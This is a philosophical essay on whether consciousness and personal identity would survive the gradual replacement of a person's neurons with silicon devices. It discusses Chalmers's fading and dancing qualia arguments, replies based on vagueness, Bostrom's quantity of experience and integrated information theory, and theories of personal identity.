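Even if the fading argument works, it leaves open whether Mara's colours stay the same. Her experience might drift from red towards blue as the devices go in without her being mistaken in the way Joe is, because at every stage she would be right when she said that a colour was vivid or that two shades differed. Chalmers therefore addresses this possibility with a separate argument, which he calls dancing qualia.

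Suppose that you see red when you look at an apple, while a silicon copy of you with the same functional organisation sees blue. Between you and the copy are cases in which chips have replaced 10% of your brain, 20%, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring cases must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. Now suppose that the silicon version of that tenth is installed in your head as a backup, with a switch that selects whether the neurons or the chips are in control. If someone flips the switch while you are looking at the apple, your experience changes from red to blue, or to some other noticeably different colour. You carry on as if nothing had happened, because your functional organisation is the same as it would have been without the flip. Repeated flips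 would make the colour change back and forth without your ever noticing.

Chalmers has the switch exchange only a tenth of the brain because, if it exchanged half, one might say that it created a new person, who would have no change to notice. With a tenth, the argument can't rule out very slight differences in colour experience, because the full change could happen in ten steps, each too small to notice. He suspects that colour experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, one switch could exchange all the relevant neurons at once, and the argument would rule out most of these differences.

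He adds that if a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, this might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our brains change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. This worry is strongest against someone who can't say which property of the material matters. Someone who thinks experience depends on a living cell's metabolism can reply that replacing a neuron's molecules leaves a living cell in place, while replacing the neuron with a chip does not.

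Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with experiencing that change. They call the person with his original visual cortex CarboBob, and the person with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue, so the experience changes when one gives way to the other. But to experience the change, SiliBob would have to remember the apple as red. Van Heuveln and his colleagues think that remembering a colour uses some of the same machinery as seeing it. That machinery is now silicon, so SiliBob remembers the apple as blue and notices no change.

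They support this with a variant in which the switch instantly replaces the whole brain and destroys the old one. The new silicon brain would be in exactly the same state if no earlier brain had ever existed, so the earlier brain can't leave it with a feeling that something has just changed. This variant is less convincing than the point about memory, because Chalmers limited the replacement to a tenth of the brain precisely to avoid replacing everything. The point about memory applies to the original case, provided that remembered colours depend on the switched part. Its drawback is that, if the person before the flip and the person after it are the same, he now has a false memory of what he was seeing a moment ago.

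Some people have looked for precedents in change blindness, in which viewers fail to notice large changes in a scene. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* explains why it is a poor match. Someone who has missed a change in a picture can usually find it when told where to look, but Bob could concentrate on the apple's colour through a thousand flips without noticing a change.

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading argument, but Mogensen notes that he now thinks the reverse. The objection about memory may help explain why the fading argument holds up better, since the objection doesn't apply to it. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so he doesn't have to compare anything with the past.

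### Could anyone be as wrong as Joe?

People with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see, seem to make a similar mistake. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, and that someone with impaired reasoning may believe anything, whereas Joe's reasoning is excellent. He therefore defends the narrower claim that no rational being whose mind is working properly could be so mistaken about its own experience.

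Block challenged this in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). He argues that Joe has a pathology of introspection, because the processes by which Joe examines his own experience give completely wrong results. Chalmers had said that Joe's processes must be working as well as the original person's because the two are functional isomorphs. But Block points out that this defines pathology by function alone, and whether function is all that matters is the question in dispute. A doctor who believes that silicon can't support experience would say that half of Joe's visual system has died. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, but suspects that somebody will find one, because something about Joe is plainly bizarre.

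Schwitzgebel explains how the error would come about. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single module in the brain does all the introspecting, and that it uses signals from the visual area to judge whether a red experience is occurring there. If chips that are perfect substitutes replaced the visual area, they would send the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the module would judge that there is a red experience whether or not there is one. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. Your eyes are fine, but you will still say that the tree is green. Introspection in a real brain is surely messier, but it would receive the same perfect imitations.

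The comparison with the tree isn't exact, because you can walk round the device and look at the tree directly, while Joe has no other way of checking his experience. Chalmers's defenders may feel that this makes Joe's error much stranger than an illusion. They may be right, but we should expect exactly this error if the chips copy every signal and experience depends on something else.

Chalmers's remaining argument is a generalisation from experience. In every familiar case, he says, a conscious and rational being can at least judge its own experience fairly accurately. Some people would deny even this. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) mentions a long-running disagreement about whether we experience only what we are attending to or a great deal more, such as the feeling of our shoes while we read. Some people on each side have introspected and become certain that they are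 right. If this is a real disagreement about experience, many sane adults are wrong about their own. Their mistakes would still be smaller than Joe's, and Block grants that no familiar case involves an error as large as his.

But every familiar case involves a brain without silicon. We can extend the generalisation to Joe only if we assume that replacing half of his brain's material makes no difference to how well he knows his own experience, and someone who suspects that the material matters has no reason to assume that.

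### Trusting Joe while doubting Robot

Schwitzgebel's main objection is that Chalmers asks the people he wants to persuade to trust Joe's reports, when they already distrust Robot's. These people suspect that a silicon brain would have no experience, however well it talked. Robot will tell them that it is conscious and describe the basketball game in detail, but if they believed Robot, they would not need the argument.

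Trusting Mara's reports is hard to justify near the end of the series. A week before her last replacement, she has about 165 million living neurons, roughly 0.2 per cent of the original number. A doctor who would not believe her after that replacement has little reason to believe her a week earlier. Going back month by month, the doctor finds no obvious point at which to start trusting her. Schwitzgebel thinks it is about equally reasonable to start with the healthy woman who signed the consent form and extend trust forwards, or to start with the finished silicon brain and extend distrust backwards. For Chalmers's argument to work, he needs a reason to believe her reports from the stages at which her experience would be fading.

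People's special authority over their own minds doesn't give us a reason to trust Joe's introspection. In an earlier post with the same title (2022), Schwitzgebel considers the view that genuine introspection can't go wrong, perhaps because a judgement such as "I am having *this* experience" contains the experience it is about. On that view, an unconscious Robot isn't introspecting when it talks about its feelings. It is only producing sentences that sound like introspection, and Joe may be doing the same. If introspection can fail, then Robot's has failed, and Joe's may have too.

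Chalmers does point to a difference between Robot and Joe. Robot has no experience, so there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong, and its mistake is easier to accept. Joe is conscious and ought to know better. This explains why Robot's false claims seem less shocking than Joe's, but not how the parts of Joe's brain that form beliefs and produce speech could detect that his experience has faded. Those parts receive exactly the same input as they would if his experience were vivid.

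### Testing chips on yourself

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed carrying out the replacement as an experiment. In her chip test, surgeons swap your neurons for a candidate material a little at a time while you check for loss of consciousness. If you notice a loss, the material has failed. If you reach the end with your experience apparently intact, you have evidence that the material can support consciousness. Unlike Chalmers's thought experiment, the test is meant to have a result that nobody knows in advance.

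Schwitzgebel and David Billy Udell criticised the test in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* because perfect chips will always pass it, and Schwitzgebel developed his objection to Chalmers from the same idea. Suppose surgeons replace the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When you check whether you still have the feeling, the rest of your brain gets the usual signals from the chips, and you carefully and sincerely conclude that you feel thirst as before. If the surgeons have already replaced the part of the brain that does the checking, a sceptic can doubt that you are introspecting at all. The chips could mislead you even if the manufacturer did not design them to, because copying a neuron's signals includes copying the ones that self-examination relies on.

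A pass is weak evidence that the devices support experience. Suppose Mara's doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that they do. If they do, Mara is certain to report that nothing has changed. If they don't, but copy every signal, she is equally certain to report it. Bayes's rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance after her report at (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), which is still 50%. The same report from a thousand patients wouldn't change it. Chalmers expects that anyone who tried his switch would report a constant shade of red, and says the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But if he is right that the report would be the same whatever happened to the experience, it can't help a doubter decide whether the experience changed.

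Imperfect chips could fail the test. If a patient said that the left half of the room had gone grey, the surgeons should stop. But her complaint would show that the devices were sending the wrong signals to the rest of her brain, which badly made devices could do even if their material can support experience. So the test could protect patients from bad engineering without showing whether silicon can be conscious.

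Schwitzgebel returned to the subject in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), where he writes that gradual replacement may be the kind of situation in which we should expect people's reports about their own experience to fail.

### Who should find the argument persuasive

Someone who already thinks that functional organisation is enough for consciousness does not need the example of Joe to be persuaded. Someone with a worked-out theory that consciousness requires living cells can fairly easily accept that Joe is possible, because her theory already implies that Robot is wrong about having any experience, and Joe is less wrong than Robot. She still has to believe that the laws of nature allow a person's experience to differ from their beliefs about it with no detectable sign.

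Chalmers's argument is most useful to a reader who vaguely feels that silicon couldn't be conscious and assumes that clear-headed people always know what they are experiencing. If perfect substitutes for neurons are possible, she can't keep both beliefs unless she accepts that consciousness could vanish suddenly during the replacement. Chalmers wants her to give up the belief about silicon. She could reasonably keep it and limit her assumption about clear-headed people to those with the kind of brain people have had so far.

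She may find the first easier to drop once she considers how much this would simplify things. If Mara, Joe and Robot all have the same experience, all three describe it accurately and one law covers them. Schwitzgebel admits that this picture is more elegant. A doubter suspects that nature is inelegant here, and the simpler picture doesn't prove her wrong, but its elegance is a modest reason to lean towards Chalmers.

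Panpsychists, who think that mind or something like it is present throughout nature, have a particular reason to doubt that experience would stay the same as neurons were replaced. On the version of panpsychism that *What Panpsychists Should Reject* examines, experience depends on the inner nature of the basic particles and on how they are put together. A neuron and a chip with the same function can differ greatly in these respects, so replacing one with the other might well change what a person feels. The paper concludes that no one should accept both panpsychism and organisational invariance, the principle that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Chalmers has shown sympathy for both.

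Before Mara signs the consent form, her surgeon can promise only that she will never complain of a loss if the devices work as specified. The surgeon can't use earlier patients' contentment to show that she will lose nothing.

Schwitzgebel himself thinks that consciousness probably does not require neurons just like ours, but for a different reason. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and intelligent species have probably evolved in some of them. Those species are unlikely to share the fine details of our biology. It would be suspicious luck if, of all the species that talk, plan and cooperate, ours were among the few with the right material for experience. He calls this a Copernican argument because it rests on the principle that we should not assume we occupy a special place.

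If he is right, a conscious brain can consist of something other than human neurons. But as he points out, it doesn't follow that it can consist of silicon chips, since every conscious species might share some feature that chips lack. He is also more cautious about attributing consciousness to machines built to imitate conscious beings than to aliens that evolved by themselves, because imitation could explain why the machines seem conscious. Mara's devices are imitations too, so her still talking like a conscious person is weaker evidence of consciousness than the same talk from an alien.

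## Could it be vague whether a half-replaced brain is conscious?

Many people know a simpler replacement argument than Chalmers's. In this version, swapping one neuron for a device can't make a conscious person unconscious, and the same is true of each later swap, so Mara must still be conscious after 86 billion swaps. This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. The reasoning must go wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where. The simple argument also works equally well in reverse. If an all-silicon Mara would be unconscious, and swapping one device for a neuron can't create consciousness, then Mara was also unconscious when she was healthy, before the first swap.

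Chalmers denies that his argument is a heap argument. A heap argument ignores borderline cases, whereas he accepts that experience might in principle fade by tiny steps until nothing is left. He rejects the intermediate cases because they would require a clear-headed person to be badly wrong about their own experience. So it isn't enough for a critic to reply that "conscious", like "heap", has no sharp boundary. The critic has to show how the lack of a boundary would allow someone halfway through the replacement to avoid Joe's mistake.

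### An answer to the simple argument

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, ask whether it would be wrong to unplug a machine that begged to stay on. They hold that experience is the basic reality, and that a living body, which constantly produces and maintains itself, is how an individual subject appears from outside. They discuss the simple argument as a challenge to this view. In that argument, the first chip makes no difference to consciousness, surgeons repeat the procedure until no neurons are left, and the final brain must be conscious because its function never changed.

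They reject the last step. A chip does what the neuron did but isn't alive, so on their view each replacement removes part of the process the experience belongs to, and experience fades while behaviour stays the same. They must also reject the first step, because even one replacement removes a little.

Bekkers and Ciaunica also predict that, during the fading, the patient's thoughts would feel more and more mechanical or foreign, as in depersonalisation, the condition of feeling detached from oneself. But finding your thoughts foreign is itself a new thought, and Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too, since nothing in Mara's brain would be doing anything new to produce it. They point to amputees, one of whom compared using a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". The comparison is weak, because an artificial limb sends the brain different signals from the old limb,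 while Mara's devices send the same signals as the neurons they replace.

They say that unchanged behaviour and reports after full replacement would be evidence against their view. But even if the person's experience had faded as they predict, perfect replacement devices would produce the same result, as with Schneider's chip test.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen has a better answer for people who think consciousness requires a living brain. On the theory he uses as an example, consciousness is a certain organisation of neural tissue, much as water is the liquid form of H2O. A silicon system with the same organisation would not be conscious, just as another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. He argues that someone who holds this theory can escape Chalmers's choice between fading and sudden loss, but not that the theory is true.

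1. Consciousness has vague boundaries, so in some cases it is unsettled whether a system is conscious.
2. An experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. When Mara watches a vivid sunset, her experience is one such pattern, and a different experience would be a different pattern.
3. Replacing neurons leaves the overall pattern as it was. It changes only the material in which the pattern occurs.
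4. What counts as brain activity is vague, because nothing fixes exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural.
5. Partway through the replacement, it is therefore unsettled whether Mara's pattern is a pattern of brain activity, and so unsettled whether she has the vivid experience of the sunset. But it is settled that she has no other experience, because no other pattern is there.

He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unsettled whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but the pedestal never holds a bronze of Plato or a blurry bronze of Aristotle.

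If this is right, Mara never sees a dull sunset, so her experience doesn't fade in Chalmers's sense. Halfway through, either she sees the sunset as vividly as ever or she sees nothing, and it is unsettled which. She also never makes Joe's mistake, because she is never both conscious and wrong about how vivid her experience is. She may still insist that she is definitely conscious when this is unsettled, but Robot makes a worse mistake, and Chalmers's argument allows for it. His principle about accurate introspection applies to conscious beings, and he bases it on familiar cases, none of which is an agreed example of borderline consciousness.

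### How there can be no last conscious moment

Avoiding a sudden loss of consciousness depends on a theory of vagueness. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

Suppose "brain activity" can acceptably be given a precise definition that requires anywhere from 30% to 70% of the neurons to be living (these numbers are invented). Mara definitely has her original experience after two years, when 80% of her neurons are left, and definitely doesn't after eight, when 20% are left. Going from 70% to 30% takes about 34 billion replacements, and it isn't true of any of them that she was conscious before it and not after it, because different definitions put the cut-off at different replacements.

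Some versions of the theory also allow degrees of truth. If the possible cut-offs are spread evenly, the sentence "Mara is having her original experience" is half true after five years and slightly less true after each further replacement. This doesn't mean that the sunset looks half as bright to her.

Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationism has an awkward consequence. However we make the word "conscious" precise, some replacement ends the experience. The sentence "some replacement ends it" is therefore true, although it isn't true of any particular replacement that it ends the experience. Readers who find this hard to accept may suspect that he has only hidden the sudden loss, not eliminated it.

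He therefore also considers epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On this theory there are no truth-value gaps, and replacing one particular neuron does end Mara's experience. Mogensen argues that such a sudden end is less strange than Chalmers thinks. If you write out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but the socks it describes don't get any paler. In the same way, the physical state that carries an experience might degrade while what it represents stays just as vivid, until too little is left to carry anything.

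This would also explain why Mara doesn't notice. People who try to examine their experience of a blue sky usually end up attending to the sky. If her experience still represents the same bright sunset, what she attends to hasn't changed.

The pencil example makes a sharp ending easier to understand, but it doesn't fully answer Chalmers's complaint. Little changes on the page when a faint sentence becomes too faint to count as one. If the same kind of boundary separates experiencing a vivid sunset from experiencing nothing, a very large difference depends on one cell. Someone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity will accept this, because for her the two boundaries are the same. A dualist like Chalmers, who thinks that laws of nature connect brains with experience, has more reason to find this hard to believe.

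### The price of the reply

The first problem is that we have to accept that consciousness can be vague, which Chalmers, Searle and others think is impossible. Their intuition is easy to share, since even the dimmest experience is an experience, and it seems that either there is something it is like to be Mara after five years or there is nothing. Once we know how much gold the statue contains, we don't feel that there is anything more to find out about it, but we do feel that there is more to find out about Mara.

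Mogensen replies that explicit arguments for a sharp boundary are few and face serious difficulties. Humans evolved from single-celled organisms by gradual changes over billions of years, and he finds it incredible that a single one of those changes made our ancestors conscious. If none did, and there are no borderline cases, then either everything is conscious or nothing is. He also thinks Chalmers can't simply assume a sharp boundary, because "brain activity" is obviously vague, and anyone who identifies consciousness with it has a reason to expect borderline cases.

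A second problem appears if the surgeons replace Mara's neurons in a different order. Suppose they replace all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. Presumably a biological theorist should say that she has lost her sight and kept her hearing, her headache and everything else. She would then be conscious and blind while sincerely saying that she can see, and Chalmers's argument would work again.

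To block this, Mogensen needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the hearing part of Mara's pattern can't support an experience of its own, because it belongs to a larger pattern that includes visual information, some of it now carried by chips. That whole pattern counts as brain activity, doesn't, or is a borderline case. But someone with ordinary blindness from brain damage can have a complete experience without sight, because the overall pattern in their brain contains no visual information and all of it is clearly brain activity.

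Holism would explain why the things a person experiences at one moment belong together, and Chalmers accepts a version of it, with some reservations. But some scientists think activity in a small area at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience. If they are right, the reply fails. Chalmers's argument would also lose some support, because such activity might never reach the processes that produce reports, and people could then have experiences they can't describe even though nothing is wrong with them. Mogensen allows that someone might reject holism for reasons that don't create this problem, and such a person could still use Chalmers's argument.

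### Less experience of the same kind

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes another way Mara's consciousness could decline without her being mistaken. He argues that if someone copied a brain in severe pain, there would be two pains that felt exactly alike, and this would be worse than one. Otherwise, torturing someone would matter less if an exact copy of their brain existed in a distant galaxy. Experience therefore has a quantity as well as a quality.

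Bostrom then argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. He considers a computer running a program that makes it conscious, whose parts are replaced with less and less reliable ones. At first each part follows its rule 99% of the time, and at the end its output is pure chance. Very occasionally, even an unreliable machine will happen to go through exactly the same states as a reliable one. In these lucky runs, the machine at the start of the series is really running the program, while the one at the end is producing random states that happen to match. There is no natural place in the series for the experience to stop, and no part of it would disappear before the others. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly, so that a machine might support 0.85 of a mind. Nothing feels different to the subject. If the experience is pain, there is less of it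 only in the sense that there is less pain when one person is suffering than when two are.

In Joe's case, his red would stay red while the quantity of his experience fell. He would have nothing to notice and would make no mistake. Bostrom presents this as a gap in Chalmers's argument and doesn't claim that silicon lacks experience. He also gives no reason why replacing a neuron with a reliable device would reduce the quantity. In his example with unreliable parts, he even assumes that a computer running the right program is conscious, and on that assumption Mara may lose nothing.

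Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't account for the end of the series. If the quality of the experience never changes as its quantity falls, Robot still has the original experience and is conscious. If the quality lasts until the final step and then disappears, vivid experience ends suddenly, and Bostrom never disputes Chalmers's argument against such a sudden end.

Bostrom could answer that the quantity reaches zero at the end. If each of Mara's 86 billion neurons supported an equal share, the last replacement would remove one 86-billionth of a mind. The experience that ended would be vivid, but there would be only a minute amount of it, and the amount would never drop sharply. This seems to meet Chalmers's demand that large effects build up gradually. But we would have to make sense of one 86-billionth of a person seeing a bright sunset, which may be no easier than making sense of Joe.

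Bostrom also considers treating the middle cases as unsettled, much as Mogensen does. He suggests that we could then make our ordinary concept, which is too blunt for such cases, more precise by allowing fractions of a mind.

### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is the information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains the basic ideas. A system's present state makes some of its past and future states more likely than they would otherwise be, and the size of this difference measures the information the system has about itself. Φ (phi) measures how much of that information is lost when the system is divided where the division loses least. A digital camera has thousands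 of light sensors and can register a huge number of scenes, but dividing it loses nothing because each sensor works alone, whereas dividing a brain loses a great deal. The theory places consciousness in the set of parts where Φ is highest, which Tononi calls a complex.

This definition doesn't require living cells, but two systems that do the same thing can have very different values of Φ, because Φ depends on physical connections and not on the program. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulating every synapse of a brain would probably not have the brain's consciousness, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around it. The computer's physical circuits would probably form many tiny complexes with very low Φ, because each part connects to only a few others. In an example from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), four logic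 gates form a single integrated system, but a 117-gate computer that simulates them exactly has no integrated information as a whole.

Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) applied this to gradual replacement. As digital simulation takes over more of a brain, Φ falls, so consciousness should fade. Supporters of the theory therefore have to accept that someone like Joe is possible.

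Shanahan imagines replacing Tononi's brain without telling him. This "Twin Tononi" goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. When doctors show him a scan of his head, he must reject the scan, deny that he is conscious or give up the theory's claim about digital brains. Shanahan thinks the twin would give up the claim. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong about being conscious. But both men say they are certain of their own consciousness for the same reasons, and the level of Φ in their brains plays no part in why they say it. This is a problem for a theory that starts from each person's certainty about their own experience.

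In another version, Tononi's captors switch his brain to the digital simulation, torture him, erase the memory and switch him back. If he believed his theory, he should accept $10,000 to go through this, since the theory implies he would feel nothing. Shanahan doubts that anyone would agree. But refusing doesn't show that the theory is false, because someone 95% sure of it could still sensibly refuse a one in twenty chance of agony. The point about certainty is harder to answer, because neither Tononi nor his twin has a way to find out which of them he is. A defender could say that the real Tononi knows he is conscious by having the experience, while the twin only produces the same words, but this just explains how their situations differ.

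Supporters of the theory still hold their position on conventional computers. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) maintains that a computer could in principle imitate everything a conscious person does without experiencing anything, or at least anything like what we experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) again uses simple systems to argue that doing the same thing doesn't guarantee having the same experience. The qualification "or at least" matters because Chalmers has asked, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts, why an ordinary computer should have no consciousness at all. The theory depends on the highest Φ among all the subsystems and levels of description, and some part of a computer presumably has a little. Tononi and Koch's tiny complexes suggest that they could accept this, though it still wouldn't give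 the simulated person an experience of a sunset.

### Mara after five years

Suppose that halfway through the replacement an observer has a complete wiring diagram of Mara's head and a recording of every neuron and device. The observer can confirm that 43 billion neurons and 43 billion devices are working, that the overall pattern of activity is what it would have been without the operation, and that this activity accounts for everything she says about the sunset.

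If Mogensen's reply is right and the halfway point is a borderline case, there is no further fact beyond these about whether Mara is really conscious, just as there is no further fact about whether the half-gold statue is really a bronze. But no measurement can show that 50% is a borderline case, since the recording doesn't show how much living tissue a brain needs to be conscious. If epistemicism is true, Mara either is or isn't conscious, but the observer can't find out which.

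Under Bostrom's proposal, Mara sees the sunset as vividly as ever, but there may be less of the experience, perhaps half. The recording would look the same whether the quantity of experience was 1, 0.5 or 0.01. The observer would need a law relating neurons and devices to amounts of experience to choose between these, and nothing Mara does could help establish one.

Under integrated information theory, the wiring matters. Shanahan had to move the simulated neurons and their connections to an outside computer to be sure that Φ would fall, but Mara's devices stay in her head. If each device has its own physical links to the thousands of cells and devices its neuron was connected to, many of the brain's feedback loops survive, and Φ might stay high. If the devices pass their signals through a few shared processors, many of those loops exist only in software, and Φ could fall a long way. Mara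 would behave identically in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell which it was by talking to her.

The observer could in principle calculate Φ from the wiring diagram, but the calculation would be impractically large. Just 100 parts can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and Mara has 86 billion parts. It is also unclear which parts to count, because neurons, molecules and whole regions all affect one another. Moon and Pae point out that two of these levels could tie for the highest value of Φ, and that the theory has no principled way to choose between them. Even if someone completed the calculation, we could infer something about Mara's experience from the result only if the theory is true. Her account of the sunset can't help test the theory, because it would be the same whatever the value of Φ.

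## Is it still the same person after every neuron is replaced?

Even if the devices work and Mara's experience never changes, she might not be the woman who signed the consent form. Personal identity means being one and the same person over time, and someone can be exactly like you without being you. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, and the twin would be at most a consolation. So even a successful argument that Mara stays conscious can't show that she is still the same person.

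### Two ships and two women

The oldest version of the problem is about a ship. The Greek biographer Plutarch reports that the Athenians kept the thirty-oared ship in which the hero Theseus had come home from Crete, replacing its planks as they rotted. Philosophers used it as their standard example when they argued about things that grow, and they disagreed about whether it was still the same ship.

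In 1655 Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone had kept the old planks as they were removed and later put them back together in the same order. That would surely be the ship of Theseus too, so there would be two ships, each the same ship as the original, which Hobbes called absurd. He thought the answer depends on what we mean by the name. If a ship is matter in a certain shape, it lasts only as long as the matter does. Replacing every plank then gave the Athenians a different ship, and replacing some gave them one that was only partly the same.

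Surgeons could in principle do the same with Mara. Suppose they keep each neuron alive after removing it, and after ten years reassemble all 86 billion in a body grown for the purpose. Unlike planks, neurons need their old connections as well as their old positions, and those connections kept changing until each neuron was removed. Neurons removed in the first year would therefore preserve an earlier state of her brain than neurons removed in the ninth. So suppose the surgeons restore every connection to its state on the day Mara signed the form. The reassembled woman would wake up expecting the operation to begin, although the woman with the replacement neurons would have been living as Mara for ten years.

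Chalmers discusses a simpler case, in which technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the record on a computer. The original man is now BioDave and the copy is DigiDave. Most people will feel that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But BioDave has both the original matter and the uninterrupted life, while in Mara's case each woman has only one of them. The reassembled woman has the original neurons, and the woman with the devices has the last ten years, the job and a family who believe she is Mara. We therefore can't use intuitions about Dave to decide which of the two advantages matters.

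### What the main theories imply for Mara

The main theories imply these verdicts about the woman with the devices at the three stages, leaving the reassembled woman aside for now.

| What a person's survival depends on | 1% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The life of an organism (Olson) | Same person | Same person | Same person, if a body run by devices is still a living animal |
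| The physical brain (McMahan, Unger) | Same person | Same person, if the devices have become parts of her brain | Same person, if a brain can consist of devices |
| Memory, character and intentions (Shoemaker, Parfit) | Same person | Same person | Same person, unless there is a rival |
| Nothing deeper than such connections (Parfit) | Same person, in any ordinary sense | Partly a choice about words | Partly a choice about words |

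Eric Olson holds that each of us is a human animal, and that an animal lasts as long as its biological life continues. Survival does not require memory or personality, so Olson can say that a patient in a permanent coma is still the person who fell ill. Mara could also survive on this view, because her heart, lungs, gut and immune system go on as before. Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, notes that on the standard biological view the brain is not essential to the organism's survival, so a person could live through a replacement that affected only the brain. Moravec's patient, whose mind ends up on a computer beside an empty skull, would not survive if the body died.

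The brainstem poses a difficulty for Olson's view. It drives breathing and helps to control the heartbeat, and Mara's surgeons replace it too. A patient doesn't die when a ventilator takes over her breathing, so perhaps Mara doesn't die when devices take over control of hers. But an organism is usually thought to be something that keeps itself going. Someone could argue that after the last replacement the animal is gone, and a machine is keeping a collection of living organs alive. The organism view needs a more exact account of what a life is before it can settle this.

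Most people find it hard to believe that they would stay behind if a surgeon moved their working brain into another body. For this reason, Jeff McMahan and Peter Unger think the brain is what matters. Roughly, McMahan requires enough of the same brain to survive and be able to support consciousness, and Unger requires physical continuity in whatever supports a person's basic mental capacities. Neither requires the same atoms, since a healthy brain constantly replaces its matter.

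On this view, losing 1% of her neurons doesn't threaten Mara's survival. People even survive a hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove half of the brain to treat epilepsy, but those patients keep one connected half. At 50% replacement, Mara's remaining 43 billion neurons are scattered among the devices and couldn't support thought without them. Whether enough of her brain exists therefore depends on whether the devices are now parts of it. Weber thinks they are, and that a single object slowly turns from a biological brain into a silicon one. If someone objects that a "brain" has to be an organ, he would call the object "mental hardware" instead, and he regards the dispute as verbal. But a theorist who thinks living tissue matters in itself will say that Mara's brain wore away over the decade, and will have trouble saying when she ceased to exist.

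John Locke thought that a person's identity extends back as far as her memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the example of an officer who remembers being flogged as a boy. The officer later becomes a general, who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Later theorists, including Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit, therefore rely on psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. These chains link the general to the boy through the officer.

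Mara has this psychological continuity at every stage, provided that her devices support a mind at all. She remembers yesterday, carries out last month's plans and still dislikes her brother-in-law. The psychological view has two versions. The narrow version requires the links to run through a continuing piece of hardware, normally the brain, so the doubt about devices applies again. The wide version allows any reliable cause. Weber suggests that the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view of personal identity.

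The reassembled woman is a problem for the psychological view because she too has a chain of memories leading back to the consent form. The two women can't both be Mara, because they are two different people. Parfit's formula therefore has a non-branching clause, under which a future person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you in the same way. Under this formula, the woman with the devices counted as Mara until the surgeons woke the other woman, and then stopped, although nothing had changed in her own head. Chalmers describes a different rule, the closest-continuer theory, under which the original person survives as the best available candidate. This would let one of the two women be Mara, but it still makes a person's survival depend on what happens to someone else.

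Some philosophers prefer to say a person can split. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, compares uploading to a very early embryo dividing into identical twins. Neither twin is the same individual as the embryo, though it would be odd to call the division a death. Weber (2025) goes further in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*, defending the idea that one person could become several distinct people.

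### Parfit's three spectra

Most of us assume there has to be a definite answer about Mara, even if nobody can find it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tried to undermine that assumption with three series of imaginary operations.

Parfit's physical spectrum is a series of imagined operations that differ only in how much of his body is replaced. In the mildest, scientists replace 1% of his cells with exact duplicates. In the middle, they replace half. In the most extreme, they destroy his body and then build a replica out of new matter. The person who wakes up always has Parfit's memories and character. If only physical continuity matters, he survives the mild operations but not the extreme one, so there should be a point in the series where he stops surviving.

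Each of these operations happens all at once, whereas Mara has had five years of tiny replacements with her brain working throughout, so her halfway stage isn't the middle of the physical spectrum. Parfit accepted that a body could have all its matter replaced in this way and remain physically continuous, as the ship does after decades of repairs.

In the psychological spectrum, a thought experiment Parfit adapted from Bernard Williams, the patient keeps the same brain and body while a surgeon flips a series of switches. Each switch replaces a few of the patient's memories and traits with some of Napoleon's, until the patient's psychology is Napoleon's. Williams had pointed out that someone who expected to be tortured after such a procedure would still fear the pain. This suggests that the patient survives, as does the thought that no single switch could end a person's existence by changing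 a few memories.

Parfit's combined spectrum is a range of imagined cases that vary both his cells and his memories. At one end, nothing happens to him. At the other, scientists destroy his body and make a copy of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. In the cases between, the person who wakes up has fewer of Parfit's cells and memories and more that are like Garbo's. Nobody would say that Parfit survives as Garbo, so a long series of small changes must be able to end a person even if no single change seems able to.

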